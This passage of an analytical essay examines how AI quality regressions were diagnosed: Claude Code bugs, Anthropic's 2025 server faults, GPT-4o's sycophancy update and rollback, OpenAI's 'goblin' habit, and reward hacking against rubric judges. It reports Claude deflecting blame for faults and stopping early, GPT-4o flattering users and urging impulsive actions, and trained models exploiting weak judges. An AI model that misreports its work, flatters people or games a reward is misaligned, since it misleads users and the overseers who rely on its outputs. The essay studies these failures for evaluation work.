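The audit attributes the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because the two roughly coincided. Cherny replied that the update changed only the display. The postmortem supports neither the audit's explanation nor its suggestion that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy.

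The audit covers only the first week of the caching bug and ends two weeks before the length limit took effect, so it provides good evidence for one of the three causes but almost none for the other two. InfoQ's judgment that the symptoms "align closely" with all three is therefore too generous.

It also includes a small failure taxonomy. The user wrote a stop hook, a script that ran whenever Claude stopped working, searched Claude's messages for certain phrases, and then prompted Claude to continue.

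| Category | Example phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging ownership of a fault | "not caused by my changes" | 73 |
| Asking for permission | "should I continue?" | 40 |
| Stopping too early | "good stopping point" | 18 |
| Labelling a fault as a known limitation | "future work" | 14 |
| Blaming the length of the session | "getting long" | 4 |

The audit gives a total of 173, but these counts add up to 149. It also reports no matches before 8 March but doesn't say when the user installed the script, which may not have been running before then. The script would also match a message in which Claude correctly reports an old bug. The audit's proposal to track such phrases across all users as an early warning is still reasonable, provided someone reads a sample of the matches.

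### Measures that could have separated the causes

Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether other measures would have caught the faults sooner, so the following table is an inference from how each fault worked.

| Measure | Comparison | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | Users on the default against users who had chosen "high" | Falls after 4 March only for those on the default |
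| Repeated actions without new information | Sessions resumed after an hour against uninterrupted ones | Rises after 26 March only in resumed sessions |
| Blocks of earlier reasoning in each request | Successive turns after an idle hour | Stays at one instead of growing |
| Coding tasks passed | System prompt with and without each line | Recovers when the length limit is gone |

Choosing which sessions to compare matters as much as choosing what to measure, because an overall rate can hide a bug that affects only some sessions. Suppose Claude needlessly repeats itself in 5% of sessions, and the bug raises this to 25% in resumed sessions, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 7%. The rate for resumed sessions alone rises fivefold, so engineers who track it separately would know where to look.

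Even then, they would have found several possible causes. The changelog lists fixes on 2 April for conversation history lost on resuming a session, on 8 April for cache failures on resuming, and on 10 April for lost context in large sessions. All of these bugs could make Claude seem forgetful or use up allowances faster. Counting the blocks of reasoning would have distinguished the caching bug from the rest, because it checks directly whether step 3 of Anthropic's plan happened. Ordinary code can run this check at every step, as it can with the constraints in AgentRx. But someone has to think of the check first, which is much easier once the bug is known.

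### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025. All three causes were in the infrastructure, not in a prompt.

| Fault | Symptom | Extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Worse answers, often for several messages in a row | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Correct the routing |
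| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine | Undo the change |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next token | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Undo the change and use an exact calculation |

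A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler bug for months. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed the bug. A developer who rewrote a prompt after a bad answer and then got a good one would have had good reason to credit the new wording.

The routing fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped the same day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change. Their evaluations didn't detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

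Anthropic also found the causes one at a time. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as fixed on 9 September, and the company kept investigating. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem of 17 September described three bugs. If Anthropic had stopped at the first confirmed cause, other users would have kept getting bad answers.

A program can easily detect stray Thai characters, and Anthropic added a test for them to its release process, but "worse answers" from a misdirected request have no such marker. Privacy rules also limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, so they can't sample traces as Husain did with the leasing assistant. Software can count repeated actions or blocks of reasoning without anyone reading the text, which avoids some of this difficulty.

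The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which users blame the model for faults in the software around it. Both of Anthropic's postmortems fit this pattern, but two incidents at one company can't show how common it is.

### What a new prompt could repair

Users could undo the lower default by changing one setting. Asking Claude in the prompt to think harder might have helped a little, and the keyword "ultrathink" raised the effort for a single turn.

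No wording could restore the reasoning that the caching bug had deleted. A user might have limited the damage by having Claude write its plan and reasons to a file, because the bug deleted only the reasoning, but the bug would still have affected the next session that sat idle for an hour. Similarly, the stop hook made Claude continue after it stopped early but didn't prevent the early stopping, and the hook was triggered 43 times on 18 March.

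The length limit was a fault in the prompt, not the software, and deleting a line fixed it. Anthropic found it because it tested the prompt too, although after a lost setting and a caching bug, an engineer might well have expected another software fault.

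## ChatGPT's flattery and goblins: faults that came from training

OpenAI has twice used a prompt to contain a fault that came from training. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users, and over the following winter OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. Each time, a new instruction could change the model's output without undoing what it had learned in training.

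### An extra reward for pleasing users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes an example in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius".

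OpenAI trains such updates in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added fresher data, changes to memory, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

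A small shift in weights can do this. In a hypothetical case, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering one.

| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users' thumbs | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total, with thumbs at 30% of the weight | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total, with thumbs at 40% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.72 |

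At a weight of 30%, training favours the candid reply, and at 40% it favours the flattering one, even though each reward's scores for the two replies stay the same. OpenAI doesn't give its actual weights or a test that isolates the effect of each change, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so the update apparently increased their influence rather than introducing them.

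### What the launch checks measured

Before the launch, OpenAI scored the model on fixed sets of requests, had experts chat with it, and ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. The scores were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

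OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a written guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that the update used as a reward. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them.

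### A patch on Sunday and a rollback on Monday

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) compares the prompts from before and after the patch. The old one included the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told the model to be honest and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first attributed the problem to the original system message, and Fortune (2025) reported the wording as a possible cause. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" sentence hadn't caused the problem. Other observers told Willison's readers much the same, since the sentence had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared. Interconnects notes that the update had changed both the prompt and the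 model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

An improvement after the patch was no evidence that the old prompt had caused the flattery, because an instruction against flattery can reduce it whatever the cause. The first diagnosis was still plausible, since the old sentence seems to invite flattery. OpenAI used the patch to mitigate much of the harm while it prepared the rollback, but it doesn't report how much the flattery fell.

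### Flattery after the rollback

The rollback undid the update, but the restored model still flattered people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than changes in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The real-traffic result is stronger evidence, because the test conversations resemble the ones used in training. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same judge supplied the training reward and measured the improvement. If so, some of the gain could come from flattery that the judge fails to recognise.

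Some of the flattery may also come from earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after later training on preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

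This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which explains why one update was worse than the version before it. But it suggests that removing a bad reward may only return a model to the level of flattery it had already learned.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025, it added more evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. Its planned remedies also included letting users choose among several default personalities. One that it later offered, "Nerdy", led to the goblins.

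### Seventy-eight times as many goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. After users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

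The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared users by personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two rates per response is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.68 / 0.3415 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Dividing Nerdy's share of mentions by its share of responses gives only 27, because that compares Nerdy responses with the average for all responses, which the Nerdy ones raise.

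The ratio showed OpenAI where to look but didn't establish a cause. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor and to acknowledge and enjoy the world's strangeness, which might produce some mentions of goblins without any special training.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the rewards of answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

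If the words and the reward were unrelated, the figure should be near 50%. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. A stronger test would score two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they say "a little goblin in the code" or "a small fault in the code". OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the difference in reward.

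### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. A habit can therefore spread beyond one personality while remaining heavily concentrated there. For example, if goblins appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of ordinary ones, and both rates tripled to 3% and 0.06%, Nerdy answers would still mention goblins 50 times as often.

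The word can spread between personalities because they all use the same weights. Training that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others.

Reusing the model's answers as training data can reinforce the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain goblins.
3. The model writes more answers with goblins.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning.
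5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a goblin, and the selection process is 1.5 times as likely to keep those answers as the rest. About 1.5% of the selected answers then contain one. If the next model produces goblins at that rate and the process repeats, the share reaches about 3.3% after three rounds. Even if the selection didn't favor goblins, the reused answers would pass the habit to a later model that never received the original reward.

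OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The data is a likely source of the habit, but OpenAI doesn't separate the data's effect from the reward's.

An experiment inspired by the goblins helps explain when a habit spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. The habit spread much less when they trained with a more distinctive "Playful Mentor" prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

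The containment largely disappeared when the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt. The gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, averaged over three prompts. A Nerdy reward might therefore spread further in a model whose ordinary training data already contains goblins. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, because Zhao and colleagues used small models and taught the habit by imitation, not by reward.

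### The instruction in Codex and the repair in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its users had switched to other personalities, and ChatGPT had mentioned goblins to them at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the model kept the learned habit.

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction appears twice. It bans mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

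| | Instruction in Codex | New reward and filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | At once, on a finished model | In models trained afterwards |
| Where it works | In Codex, while the instruction is present | In every product that uses those models |
| What it does to the habit | Discourages the model from showing it | Removes sources from which the model learns it |
| Possible cost | The model avoids a useful comparison with an animal | The filter removes legitimate text about animals |

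The instruction let OpenAI offer GPT-5.5 in Codex without waiting for a new model. OpenAI doesn't report how many mentions of goblins the instruction prevented. The company does publish a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creatures back, which implies that the model still has the habit.

The instruction also didn't cover ChatGPT. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a conversation in May about a presentation, in which ChatGPT mentioned a "spreadsheet goblin" and "little formatting goblins". The title is a little unfair, since the known instruction was for Codex and the repairs in training were for later models. The writer added "And don't mention goblins!" to their personal instructions for ChatGPT, which is another prompt that leaves the underlying habit in place.

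Zhao and colleagues measured how well a prompt can suppress a more serious trained behaviour. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which it then did 100% of the time. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut this to 26.2%, while the model without this training accepted none under the same prompt. Such an instruction is valuable in an emergency, but it did not fully undo the training.

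They also tested a way to contain a habit during training by penalising changes to the model's answers when it has no system prompt. With this penalty, Llama still mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 6.1% under the other prompts. A developer who wants just one eccentric personality could try this before the habit spreads, whereas a ban added later has to suppress the habit in every conversation.

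The evidence that OpenAI's own fix worked is less complete. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the causes OpenAI found, but its account includes no results for a model trained entirely after those changes.

### Counting goblins and judging flattery

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with ordinary software, without writing a rubric or testing an LLM judge. The same count allowed it to compare models, personalities and stages of training. Some mentions are legitimate, such as when a user asks about a fantasy novel, but a large rise soon after a launch is still easy to see.

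But someone first had to choose which word to count. "Overfamiliar" covered many possible habits, and the safety researcher picked out one of them to measure. The first count also missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI found later. Adding every animal would have produced false alarms, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A word count also can't detect a goblin in a picture. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn, it made a drawing from text characters, shown in The Decoder, that looks more like a goblin.

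No single word identifies flattery. "Great idea" is sycophantic if the plan is bad but accurate if it is good, so a judge needs the context and a definition of sycophancy. The experts felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI couldn't get a rate of sycophancy from that impression to compare with the previous version, and it had no launch evaluation that measured one.

Adding a single sycophancy score might not have been enough either. Yang and colleagues used three published tests that measure different behaviours. The table shows the scores before and after supervised fine-tuning.

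| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9% → 53.4% | 78.4% → 60.5% | 59.0% → 50.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.4% → 91.8% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 84.8% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41.2% → 76.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

Fine-tuning made all three models better at sticking to a correct answer but more sycophantic in the other two ways. A team that tested only factual questions would have concluded that sycophancy was falling. A launch check needs a separate category and criterion for each behaviour, such as "the reply withdraws a correct answer even though the user has given no new evidence".

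Even a clear count doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. OpenAI knew about the 175% rise in November but found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when it split the count by personality.

### When a criterion becomes a reward

A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate when a team uses a criterion only for monitoring, but when the team uses the same criterion as a training reward, the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly credits. It was reasonable to want a playful style from the Nerdy personality, but the reward for it taught the model to mention goblins. RIFT calls such a criterion "hackable".

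Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this effect with medical and scientific rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly met criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

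| Training judge | Medical rubrics | Science rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with that judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. So a judge tested before training can become less reliable during training, as the model's answers change to suit it.

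In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion joined several requirements and the reply met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the reply had only implied. In the rest, the reply was too imprecise, for example because it only mentioned the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but the proportions of each kind were similar.

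A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Even when a model had been trained with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred its answers only when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers. Training had made answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so a longer answer could score higher even if it was worse. The judges without a rubric could be wrong too, but this kind of disagreement is a good reason for people to read the answers.

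The way software adds up the points can also encourage bad answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that, under a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for failing an essential one. With the kettle rubric, a reply that apologises and tells the customer to keep the kettle, but never confirms the refund, scores (2 + 3) / 10 = 0.5. A reply that only confirms the refund also scores 0.5. If the first is easier to write, the scores do not push training towards the second.

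One alternative is to award points for a bundle of criteria only if the reply meets all of them. The judge should still give a separate verdict on each criterion, as with the medical bundles, because partly met bundles were the largest source of error in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes another approach, Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to exploit a single faulty criterion, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* itself tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

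A team can also keep some measures out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. For the Nerdy personality, one such measure could be how often the model uses words that have become much more common since the previous model. Software could compile a list of these words without anyone having to think of goblins first, and a person could then decide which words belong on it.
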